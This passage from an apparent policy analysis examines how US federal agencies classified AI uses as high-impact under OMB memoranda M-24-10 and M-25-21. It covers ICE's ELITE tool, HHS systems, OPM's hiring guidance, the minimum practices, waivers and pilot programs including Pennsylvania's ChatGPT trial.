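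The critique is more persuasive on translation. DHS decided that a tool ICE was developing to interpret for non-English speakers did not affect rights, apparently in part because ICE would not use it alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. But officers might well use the tool to explain a deadline, and a person who misses the deadline because of a bad translation could lose a right. An officer who does not speak the language would also find it hard to notice the mistake.

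### Homeland Security in January 2026

In January 2026, DHS published its next yearly inventory, the first under M-25-21. Law enforcement was the most common AI use listed, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Hysen's figures and those FedScoop reported for active uses allow a comparison with 2024.

| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
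| Rights- or safety-impacting, or high-impact | 39 | 51 |
| Presumed to be so, but determined not | 27 | 46 |
| Ruled out, as a share of the two rows above | 41% | 47% |

The labeled uses made up about a quarter of the total in both years. DHS ruled out a somewhat larger share of the candidates in 2026, but it was already ruling out many under the stricter procedure of M-24-10, so the change of memorandum can explain only part of the 46.

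For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the AI only supports a decision. Many belonged to CBP and ICE. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications were "jarring to see". Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings was more measured, calling the definition "a pretty high definitional bar". The count alone doesn't show whether DHS was right, since many of the 46 could be as harmless as the photo checker. DHS revised some of its labels later in the year, and other agencies revised some of theirs around the April deadline.

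### ELITE

The most disputed of the 46 is Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies to ICE. It went into operation in June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a language model extracts addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants. ICE officers then review the leads, decide which to act on and share them across offices to coordinate operations.

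DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact but determined that it was not. Its written justification is that the AI produces only addresses in a standard format, officers check them, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

Journalists have described a much broader tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. It reported that ELITE shows potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other sources, and Fortune (2026) reported that they include Medicaid data. Palantir and DHS did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. 404 Media also published *Here is the User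 Guide for ELITE*, based on a guide that describes the same map, dossiers and scores.

Both accounts may be accurate. M-25-21 covers only functions that rely on AI, and a map of database records does not need AI. The confidence score might not need it either, if it follows rules that a person wrote. DHS can therefore classify the tool without considering much of what worries critics. This complies with the memorandum, but someone who reads only the justification will learn little about how ICE uses the tool.

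DHS still has to show that the extracted addresses are not a principal basis for any significant decision. It can plausibly argue that they are not a principal basis for deciding whom to arrest, because that decision can depend on a person's record and immigration status. The argument is weaker for deciding which home to visit, because an address is almost always a principal basis for that decision. If the model takes an old address from a warrant, officers may go to a stranger's door. Checking each address against its source would prevent some of these mistakes, but DHS gives no error rate and does not report how often officers reject a lead. 404 Media reported that Just Futures Law, a legal group for immigrants, has sued for records that could provide some of the missing information, including contracts, training material and communications between ICE and Palantir.

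### Health and Human Services

HHS labeled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact in its 2025 inventory. It listed another 13 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The share of high-impact uses was 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. One of the two at HHS is a planned identity check for adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other is an identity-proofing tool at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

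HHS reported four rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, so its count was already low before M-25-21. Some of the entries are probably research or office tools that don't belong in the high-impact category. But HHS also works on health care and benefits, which are on the list of presumed high-impact uses. None of the four 2024 uses is listed as high-impact in the new inventory. Two of them concern children in the care of the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after unaccompanied migrant children and those whom border officials have separated from their parents.

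A Palantir system called ACF Horizons processes information about the separated parents. Under a legal settlement, CBP must send the office certain details about each parent, but these arrive as a block of text and some are missing. Staff used to track them by hand, inconsistently. The system extracts the details and flags gaps so that staff can follow up sooner. HHS called the system safety-impacting in 2024, but in 2025 determined that it was not high-impact because it is "narrowly focused" on extracting data and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.

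HHS has a point, since the software does not decide where a child goes and may be more reliable than the old method. But if it records the wrong parent or misses the reason for a separation, staff may act on the error or fail to follow up. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that the margin for error in such work is "extremely low". An error rate would help show whether the lower classification is safe, but the justification is only about two sentences long.

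The other tool handles "notices of concern", which are reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care. The office received hundreds a day and had a backlog. In 2024, HHS planned for the AI to recommend which notices staff should deal with first. The closest entry in 2025 has a different title and mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If HHS dropped the recommendations, it had a good reason to change the label, because the order in which staff handle notices can determine how soon someone checks on a child. But HHS did not explain the change or answer FedScoop's questions. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* noted that HHS also left out the identification numbers that could have linked the two entries.

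HHS's classification of a planned scholarship tool is harder to defend. The tool would read essays from applicants for health-service scholarships and do "the first cut at scoring". HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact, although the definition covers access to education and other programs. The tool is not yet in use, but that does not explain the omission, because the list of presumed uses also covers expected uses.

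### The 2026 memo on AI in hiring

OPM published the most detailed defense of the agencies' position in August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) advised agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring, from drafting job announcements to screening résumés, are generally not high-impact. He developed the advice in consultation with OMB, but it is not an official OMB interpretation, and each agency still has to make its own determination.

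OPM issued it because agencies had been "overly cautious". In Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the office's chief information officer argued that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Personnel staff who try something new risk being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency get the benefits, so many of them do nothing. Hiring takes an average of 87 days, against a target of 80, and some applicants take other jobs. Starr did not estimate how much of the delay comes from caution about AI.

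Kupor's test is whether an official or the AI supplies the justification for a decision. If the official reads the application, reaches an independent conclusion and can defend it using the record, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If the official merely repeats the AI's reasoning, or signs off on its results without checking the application, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

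Kupor set stricter conditions for software that scores or ranks applicants. An official must review the whole application package and justify the result from it. Each score must also be traceable to the applicant's answers and to the crediting plan, the agency's scheme for rating candidates. A recruiter who reads only the top hundred applications fails these conditions, because no one has reviewed the other 1,900. The memo is more demanding here than its summary suggests. But Kupor also allowed officials to review how a score came about "in summary form", which an agency in a hurry might take as permission to skip the applications.

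Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. He objected mainly to the advice on evaluating applicants, because an agency may not have to apply the minimum practices even when AI summarizes and assesses a candidate and makes a recommendation that strongly influences the decision. He added that the high-impact label does not forbid a tool, as Kupor also said. This weakens the case for avoiding the label, since an agency that applies it too widely can still use the AI if it does the extra testing and paperwork.

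Kupor's test also has a weakness, because the reason an official gives for a decision can differ from what caused it. Suppose a summary leaves out a relevant job, and the recruiter skims the résumé and misses it too. The written rejection will cite the résumé and look independent of the summary that influenced the recruiter. Kupor tried to prevent this by requiring that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. But the official can be sure of that only by reading them carefully, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

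Even when a use is not high-impact, agencies must verify that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly and that applicants with disabilities can use the system, and they must keep a way for applicants found ineligible to seek reconsideration. For résumé screening, Kupor also called for sampling and quality checks, especially on results that would remove someone from consideration. Those checks could show whether recruiters exercise independent judgment. His model form for a determination has a box for each answer, a space for a "concise explanation", and a commitment by the agency to revisit the decision if an audit finds that the human review is not working.

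## The minimum practices, the duty to stop, and the waivers

If an agency decides that its hiring software is high-impact, it must follow seven minimum practices to use it. Agencies had a year to document that they had followed these practices for AI already in use when Vought issued M-25-21 in April 2025. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless its Chief AI Officer waives the missing practice or the use is a pilot that meets certain conditions.

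### The seven practices

Agencies mostly check their own work. They must document each practice, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the documents before the AI goes into use.

The first practice is testing. Before deployment, the agency must develop tests and risk mitigation plans that reflect the real-world results it expects, and identify the expected benefits. To test the hiring software, a personnel office could take 2,000 old applications, ask specialists to pick the best 100 without seeing the scores, and count how many of those the software leaves out of its own top 100. If it leaves out 30, the office must decide for itself whether that is too many and whether one batch of old applications is enough, because M-25-21 gives it no way to tell.

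Testing is harder when the agency cannot inspect the product. The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) says that most of the department's AI systems were commercial products and that it generally had no access to their code, models or data. In such cases, M-25-21 requires an agency to query the AI and observe its outputs, or to send evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. The first method would suit the hiring software, since the office can submit applications and record the scores. The second lets the vendor run the test on its own product. Vought also encouraged agencies to keep vendors from training their systems on the test data, because doing so would make the software look more accurate than it is.

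The impact assessment is the main document. It must cover:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with plans to reduce any harm
- a schedule for reassessing the system, including after significant modifications
- costs and expected savings
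- the results of an independent review
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have taken part in developing the AI. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but can sign even if they are unfavorable. M-25-21 does not require the reviewer to repeat any tests, and it does not list test results among the contents of the assessment, so a reviewer could finish the review without learning how many good applicants the software missed. An official may accept any level of risk.

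After deployment, the agency must monitor the AI through testing and periodic human review, "where feasible". It must look for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law, and take "appropriate" steps to fix them. This matters for the hiring software because the vendor may replace the underlying model, or a new kind of vacancy may attract applicants unlike those in the original test. M-25-21 does not set an interval for the reviews or specify how far performance can fall before the agency must act.

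The agency must periodically train the people who use the AI, and the training must be specific to the system. A recruiter, for example, should know whether the difference between scores of 79 and 82 means anything. The agency must also assess and oversee its operators, but it chooses how. It could give recruiters a few applications with deliberately wrong scores and see who notices, or have them watch a video once a year.

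Human oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", which leaves the agency to decide much of what "suitable" means. When practicable and consistent with its existing practices, the agency must also provide a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. If the hiring software cannot read an application, for example, a fail-safe could send it to a recruiter instead of scoring it zero. M-25-21 does not require anyone to test the fail-safe.

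Agencies must give people affected by a decision made with AI access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They can use an existing appeal process. The Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, began using a high-impact screening tool called Answer Engine in June 2026 and marked the appeal process as not applicable, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the tool could contribute to someone losing the freedom to travel or being detained. DHS may have had a reason, but the phrase "when appropriate" allows an agency to skip appeals in cases where a mistake would be serious.

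The last practice requires agencies to give end users and the public a way to comment on the AI, where appropriate, and to use the feedback in their decisions. Vought recommended methods such as usability tests, surveys and public hearings but did not require any of them, so a comment box on the job application site might be enough.

### What changed from M-24-10

M-24-10 had 15 practices. Nine applied to both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI.

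| Practice in M-24-10 | Applied to | In M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Both | Kept, with costs, a reassessment schedule and a signature added |
| Testing in a real-world context | Both | Kept as pre-deployment testing |
| Independent evaluation | Both | Merged into the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Both | Kept |
| Human review at least once a year, with new tests | Both | Merged into monitoring, without a fixed interval |
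| Mitigation of emerging risks | Both | Merged into monitoring |
| Operator training | Both | Kept |
| Human oversight and fail-safe | Both | Kept |
| Public notice in plain language | Both | Dropped as a practice, though the inventory remains |
| Testing for differences between demographic groups, and mitigation | Rights-impacting | Dropped; the impact assessment covers plans against unlawful discrimination |
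| Consultation with affected communities | Rights-impacting | Reduced to an option to give feedback |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights-impacting | Merged into monitoring for violations of civil rights law |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Rights-impacting | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting | Kept, and extended to all high-impact AI |
| Choice of a human alternative | Rights-impacting | Dropped, except for some pilots |

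Bowman's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries said that M-25-21 kept a significant number of the earlier practices, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table supports this. M-25-21 is slightly broader in one respect, because appeals and feedback now also apply to AI that affects only safety.

But the practices that survived are often weaker than their names suggest. In M-24-10, OMB told agencies to show through testing that the AI would deliver its benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks, "or else the agency should not use the AI". Agencies were also not supposed to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. Neither passage set a numerical threshold, but both tied the decision to use the AI to the evidence. Under M-25-21, the agency instead has to run the tests and complete the assessment, and an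 official then accepts the risk. Vought did keep a general instruction to stop using AI when its risks cannot be properly mitigated.

Independent review changed in a similar way. M-24-10 assigned it to the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or an office that already tested systems. The reviewers had to examine the impact assessment and the test results, and make sure the system worked as intended. Their evaluation also had to be part of a formal release or oversight process, such as the security authorization that federal computer systems need. M-25-21 only requires the reviewer to identify concerns and gaps in the assessment.

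The loss of notice makes appeals less useful. M-24-10 required an agency to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to explain how to contact the agency. It allowed exceptions, for instance during a criminal investigation. An applicant who does not know that software ranked her 1,400th has no reason to ask for a human review of the score. She may still receive notice under another law, but it might not mention the AI.

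Agencies also did not have to offer a human alternative when they used AI solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes, and a Chief AI Officer could waive the requirement if it would cause the agency undue hardship. Removing the requirement therefore matters most for ordinary services, where a person might reasonably prefer to deal with an employee.

The demographic tests are a bigger loss because they had already changed how at least one agency worked. DHS had used its Hurricane Score since 2019, but tested it adequately for bias only after the review under M-24-10. Under M-25-21, an agency must still describe any data it holds on legally protected groups and plan for the risk of unlawful discrimination. But it no longer has to measure whether the AI makes more mistakes about one group than another, which is often how an agency would discover such discrimination.

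### The duty to stop

If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duty covers only the AI, so a personnel office could turn off the scores and keep using the rest of its hiring system. Vought set no deadline for the shutdown. This gives agencies time to arrange a replacement, which is sensible for a hospital system, but makes it hard to say when an agency has taken too long.

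Vought also required agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level" until they fix it. An agency could therefore complete all seven practices and still have to stop using a system, although the agency itself decides what level is appropriate.

M-25-21 makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for overseeing compliance but does not specify who orders a shutdown. The Department of Justice's plan for M-24-10 gave that job to its Chief AI Officer. If a use lacked a required practice and had no waiver, the officer would suspend its deployment or, if it was already running, terminate it. The department would follow the same procedures it uses to shut down technology that breaks its privacy or computer security rules.

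The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) is less definite. Energy officials rely on self-reporting to find high-impact uses, then work with each use's owner to confirm the practices. If the owner cannot carry them out, the Chief AI Officer decides whether a waiver is appropriate or whether "use case termination may be required". Both departments depend on programs to report what they are doing, so an owner who wrongly reports that testing is complete may never come to the Chief AI Officer's attention.

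One commenter on the draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI. OMB replied that its power came from the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act and its longstanding authority over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to make budget approval depend on an agency's compliance. OMB declined to commit to that penalty in advance, partly because the relevant laws and orders did not mention it.

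If an agency continues a noncompliant use, OMB can ask for its documents, hold an accountability review or raise the matter when preparing the president's budget. M-25-21 does not require OMB to do any of these, and contains no procedure for OMB to order an agency to shut off a particular system. DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its high-impact uses in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that there were "pretty big questions" about what had happened with those uses in the meantime.

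### The December 2024 deadline and its extensions

M-24-10 first required agencies to stop using AI that did not meet the minimum practices. OMB's draft gave them until August 1, 2024 to put the practices in place. Many commenters thought this was too soon, and some pointed out that OMB would not issue its rules on buying AI until about September. OMB moved the deadline to December 1.

Agencies that needed more time could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to a year for a particular use. They had to apply by October 15, 2024, explain why they could not comply, describe how they would limit the risks in the meantime and set out a plan for complying.

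OMB granted extensions for 206 uses. The CIO Council reported that agencies most often needed more time to complete independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered each agency's reasons, its plans for reducing risk, and whether a refusal would interrupt critical government services. The council did not report how many requests OMB refused, so the number granted does not show how strict OMB was.

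At least eight of the 206 extensions must have gone to uses that were missing from the list of 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses. Burgan (2024), a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, wrote that DHS had 34 of the 227. Hysen reported that DHS had received only five extensions, so at least 29 of its listed uses had none. That leaves at most 198 listed uses that could have had one. Dividing 206 by 227, which gives 91%, therefore overstates the share of listed uses that had extensions.

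Some of them may have belonged to the Justice Department, whose entries arrived late. Its officials had written in October that they expected to use extensions, because they did not plan to finish impact assessments and quantitative testing for all rights- or safety-impacting uses until 2025. The 206 extensions equal about 59% of the 351 uses on the late January list. This is probably a better estimate, but it understates how common extensions were among systems in operation, because the list also includes systems that agencies had not yet deployed, which did not need extra time.

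Martorana reported more favorable figures in January 2025. Agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Many uses could still have needed extensions, since a use required one if it lacked a single practice. Agencies also had two months between the last date for requests and the December count to finish an assessment. But Martorana's figures also show that slightly more than half of the rights-impacting uses had no process for either appealing the AI's output or choosing a human alternative. Some of those were probably exempt, but the 80% figure gives too favorable an impression of how much agencies had done.

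The five DHS extensions let officers keep using tools whose accuracy the department had not fully documented. One was a body scanner that looks for hidden objects on pedestrians at Customs and Border Protection facilities, where an alert can lead to a pat-down. Two were tools that search social media for information about people whom officers already consider of interest. The others were a translation app for informal conversations and a tool that finds faces in video evidence. DHS needed more information from the vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring, and Hysen expected to get it well before the extensions ended on December 1, 2025.

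OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 before the extensions ran out. The new memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026, so a use with a one-year extension gained another four months, despite the rule against renewals. An agency that had planned around the draft deadline of August 2024 got 20 more months. Agencies also no longer had to complete the practices that Vought dropped.

### Waivers

M-25-21 has no extensions, so an agency that cannot meet a practice for a high-impact use has to stop, obtain a waiver or run the use as a pilot. The Chief AI Officer grants waivers, each for a specific AI application or component, and may not delegate the decision to a lower official. There are two permitted grounds, and the officer must support either one with a written risk assessment of the particular system:

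- Following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall.
- Following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground covers cases where a safeguard would itself cause harm. Suppose an emergency agency has a tool that predicts where a wildfire will spread, and a full independent review would not finish until after the fire season. The agency might reasonably conclude that people are safer with the tool than without it. The second ground is much broader because M-25-21 does not define "unacceptable" or "critical". An agency with a large hiring backlog could argue that both words apply to its situation.

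Once the Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver, the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence, but the waiver does not need OMB's approval. The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the system or its context changes significantly. The agency also publishes a summary. For AI withheld from its public inventory, OMB's 2025 reporting guidance requires the agency to report only how many uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each.

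Most of this system comes from M-24-10. Commenters on the draft worried that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion, and some wanted time limits on waivers or no waivers at all. OMB responded by adding the yearly certification and the public summary. A yearly certification is weaker than a time limit, because the officer who granted the waiver can renew it indefinitely.

The Department of Energy has one of the few waivers that agencies have disclosed. It concerns a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from earlier work. According to FedScoop, the department's April 2026 inventory has an unusual answer to the question about independent review: "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." (CAIO stands for Chief AI Officer.)

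The waiver is odd because the department classified the tool as not high-impact, so there was nothing to waive. Los Alamos is also one of the contractor-operated laboratories outside M-25-21's scope, unless it was using the AI on the department's behalf. The department may have reclassified the tool after granting the waiver, or applied the practices voluntarily. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Either way, the tool searches old documents for lessons, so the example reveals little about how agencies use waivers for systems that need them, such as those that decide who gets a job.

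### How agencies organized the work

M-25-21 requires each agency that uses or expects to use AI to publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. The first plans were due at the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found only about 20 of them. It found neither a compliance plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time for nine of the roughly two dozen large agencies. A government shutdown had begun by then, and the Justice and Defense departments indicated they would publish later.

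The agencies that did publish had organized the work in different ways:

| Agency | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Labor | A form for each use that records how it follows the practices, which the department reviews on an ongoing basis |
| Homeland Security | A department-wide framework for managing AI risk |
| Energy | A working group from across the department and a checklist for identifying high-impact uses |
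| Transportation | A review committee that advises the chief data and AI officer, and a mandatory database of uses, waivers and risk plans |
| Federal Reserve | A program team that keeps the records and reports to OMB |

The Department of Energy's information office, which already reviews plans to buy technology, now asks for a completed checklist when the purchase involves AI. This can catch a high-impact use before the department has paid for it, when changing the contract or choosing another product is still fairly easy. The department also collects reports during the yearly inventory. Its senior AI board has to meet only once a year, so most decisions about individual uses will have to happen elsewhere.

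Transportation's arrangement gives the Chief AI Officer advice from people outside the program requesting the tool. Labor's form leaves a record that an inspector can later compare with the system. Both could make the practices more than a formality, but the plans describe procedures and do not show whether staff follow them. FedScoop noted that the plans had changed only slightly from the previous year's.

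Seventeen of the 20 plans covered waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission had not yet developed a process. No agency reported granting one. Labor, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency reported that they had found no use that needed a waiver. The others described how they would handle waivers but did not say whether they had any.

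### Who should grant relief

Agencies need a way to depart from the practices because OMB wrote a single set of rules for a very wide range of systems, and a safeguard that is essential for one can be pointless for another. OMB gave the example of text-summarizing software, which an agency should test differently if it summarizes news articles than if it reviews applications for veterans' benefits. Officials who know the program are more likely than a budget examiner to notice when a practice does not fit.

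An automatic shutdown could also do harm. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the first 2024 list, according to FedScoop. Some of the AI it uses today helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. If one of those tools works well but the department is still waiting for a vendor's description of the training data, patients may be better off if doctors keep using the tool. The missing document still matters, but an agency can obtain it without turning off the tool.

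These arguments support allowing relief, but they do not show that an agency should grant it to itself. M-25-21 makes Chief AI Officers responsible for both promoting AI adoption and ensuring compliance. An officer who refuses a waiver may have to shut down a system that the agency's leaders want. Vought's rule against delegation at least makes a senior official accountable for the decision, but it does not remove this conflict.

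M-24-10's extensions had two advantages over waivers: they required OMB's approval, and they ended on a fixed date. OMB's review may not have been demanding, since it granted so many extensions and its staff would have struggled to examine more than 200 systems closely in six or seven weeks. But each request at least had to include a plan for full compliance, whereas an agency issuing a waiver under M-25-21 only has to explain why it should be free to skip a practice.

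We can't tell from the small number of waivers whether agencies are using their discretion well. Agencies may have put the practices in place, but an agency can also have no waivers while it is still working out how to comply. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* reports no waivers and no plans to issue any, yet the department would take until January 10, more than a month after the December 2024 deadline, to verify its path toward compliance.

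Agencies can also decide that a use is not high-impact, which is easier than waiving the practices. That decision frees the use from all seven, whereas a waiver usually removes one or two and requires a yearly certification. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers are "worth paying attention to" because they could show how agencies are really managing risk. Applicants would learn from a waiver for the hiring software which safeguard was missing and why. If the agency instead decided that the software was not high-impact, applicants would learn only why the safeguards did not apply, and the agency would not have to disclose which ones were missing.

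## Pilots and sandboxes

An agency can also use high-impact AI without a waiver by running it as a pilot, a limited trial of a tool on real work. If the personnel office tries its hiring software on a few vacancies, a bad score can still cost a real applicant the job. A sandbox is a closed technical environment in which staff test a model without live data, so its mistakes do not reach the public. (The term also has a meaning in regulation, where a regulatory sandbox gives outside firms temporary relief from some rules while they try out a product under supervision.)

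### The pilot exemption

M-25-21 exempts pilots of a "proposed" use from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
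- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption is reasonable because an agency can learn some things about a tool only by using it. Testing the hiring software on old applications, for example, won't show whether recruiters stop reading applications with low scores. A small trial can show this with less risk than a full launch.

However, M-25-21 does not define "limited" or set a maximum length or number of users for a pilot. Ten recruiters using the software for three months would clearly qualify, but a large agency could argue that two hundred recruiters over two years is also limited, since it employs many more. The agency also decides when the pilot is over, and doesn't have to decide in advance what result would end it. Once the pilot is over, the exemption presumably lapses and the agency must complete the practices or stop using the software.

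It is also unclear who has the right to opt out. A recruiter who uses the software interacts with it, but an applicant may never see it. The better reading includes the applicant, because she has the most to lose and would benefit most from notice. If so, she can opt out during the pilot, but M-25-21 does not give her that choice once the agency fully deploys the software.

A pilot needs less justification than a waiver, although it can set aside more of the practices.

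| | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Practices it lifts | One or more, as specified in the waiver | All seven, except where practicable |
| Grounds | Greater risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | None beyond the four conditions |
| Written risk assessment | Required | Not required |
| Can the Chief AI Officer delegate the decision? | No | Not addressed |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | Inventory entry only |
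| Public summary | Required | Inventory entry only |
| Yearly recertification | Required | Not required |

The inventory contains little information about how long pilots last. Agencies have to report a pilot's start date but not a planned end date. OMB's 2025 reporting guidance defines a pilot circularly, as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity". For more context, a footnote cites the paragraph of M-25-21 on waivers instead of the one on pilots.

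DHS listed the Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, a high-impact tool for detecting people in distress in the water, as a pilot in January 2026, but it had been operational since September 2024, according to FedScoop. The two descriptions may not conflict, because OMB's form has a single field for the date a use became operational or its pilot began. Either way, the tool had been running for about 16 months, and DHS did not have to answer the inventory's risk questions about it because it was listed as a pilot. DHS had retired the tool by its July update. In that update, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license-plate tool that was already operational back to pilot status, although the exemption is for "proposed" uses.

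The inventories also can't show how many earlier pilots became permanent. The 2024 form had no pilot stage, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Its closest category, "implementation and assessment", covered systems undergoing functionality and security testing. The next category was "operation and maintenance". An agency trying a chatbot with fifty employees could plausibly have chosen either.

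The best-documented government pilots did not rely on this exemption. DHS finished its three generative AI pilots before M-25-21 existed, and the memorandum does not apply to Pennsylvania or California. These programs still show what governments measure in a trial and what they do with the results.

### Homeland Security's three pilots

DHS announced its pilots in March 2024 and had tested all three tools by October, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024). FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* also covered what two of the three offices planned to do next.

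| Office | What the AI did | Reported lesson | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) | Simulated refugees and asylum seekers so that officers could practice interviews | Officers liked it, particularly its usability | Assess AI for more officer training |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Summarized investigative reports and found key phrases across documents | Open-source models were flexible enough for experiments | Keep testing and improving the models |
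| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Drafted plans for reducing damage from disasters | Users first need to understand AI and give feedback | No specific plan reported |

The immigration pilot was the most successful and the safest of the three. Michael Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, wanted the simulated asylum seekers to "hallucinate" and be slightly inaccurate, because real interviews often involve an interpreter and some confusion. An invented detail can be useful in a practice interview, but in a summary of an investigative report it could point officers toward the wrong person.

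DHS hoped the training tool would help trainees retain information, make their decisions more accurate and reduce the need for retraining, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. USCIS could have tested this by training one group of officers with the tool and another without it, then giving both groups the same cases. The results DHS announced were about whether officers liked the tool.

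FEMA tried its tool with communities in two of its regions. The tool drew on public documents, and people had to check what it wrote. The stakes were fairly high because a local government needs an approved plan to be eligible for certain grants, and two of those grant programs allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal 2023. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* promised regular audits and rigorous data checks, but the lesson DHS announced was about users' understanding, not how often the drafts were wrong or left out a hazard.

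The pilots uncovered a problem that a review on paper might have missed. David Larrimore, a senior technology official at DHS, told an industry event that the hardest part was recognizing that the department's data "was garbage" (MeriTalk, 2024). Staff had to work hard on the data before the models could use it well. Other agencies planning a similar tool may find that a model that performs well on a vendor's clean test data does much worse on old government records.

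In January 2025, DHS published a playbook for other public bodies based on its experience. According to Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025), the playbook's seven lessons include checking existing infrastructure before deployment and continuing to measure and monitor the AI. The news accounts of the pilots give no error rate for any of the three tools. DHS seems to have used the results to decide how fast to proceed, since it was more eager to expand the training tool than FEMA's planning tool.

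### Pennsylvania's employee pilot

Pennsylvania published much more about its trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of OpenAI's chatbot. It gave the tool to 175 employees in 14 agencies over 12 months, ending in March 2025. The employees volunteered, and 136 of them gave direct feedback, mostly through short surveys every other week for about eight weeks and a final survey. Researchers also ran focus groups and interviewed some participants.

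The best-known result comes from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). Participants saved an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day, while using the tool for an average of 35 minutes. Both figures are participants' own estimates from the exit survey. Nobody timed the same tasks with and without ChatGPT, and people who had stopped using it may have ignored the survey, which would raise the average. The report acknowledges that the participants did not represent the state's workforce.

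More than 85% of participants described their experience as somewhat or very positive. At the start they expected to use the tool for six tasks on average, but they later reported using it for about three.

Pennsylvania's report describes ChatGPT's mistakes through quotations from employees, but the state did not measure how often the tool was wrong. Some of the mistakes were serious. One participant asked for relevant court cases, found that those ChatGPT cited did not exist or did not contain the law it described, and wrote that its answers to legal questions were "almost never correct". Another found that it had made up the years of legal experience required for certain positions. If nobody had noticed, the state could have turned away qualified lawyers. Participants named writing, brainstorming and summarizing both as the tool's main successes and as the tasks where it most often disappointed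 them, so an agency can't avoid the errors by limiting the tool to tasks it is good at.

A year later, more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* attributes the expansion to "the success of the pilot". But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI at work* (2026), only 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise by August 2026, at $25 a month each. Fewer than a quarter of the users had the product that the pilot tested, and most of the others used tools that cost the state nothing extra.

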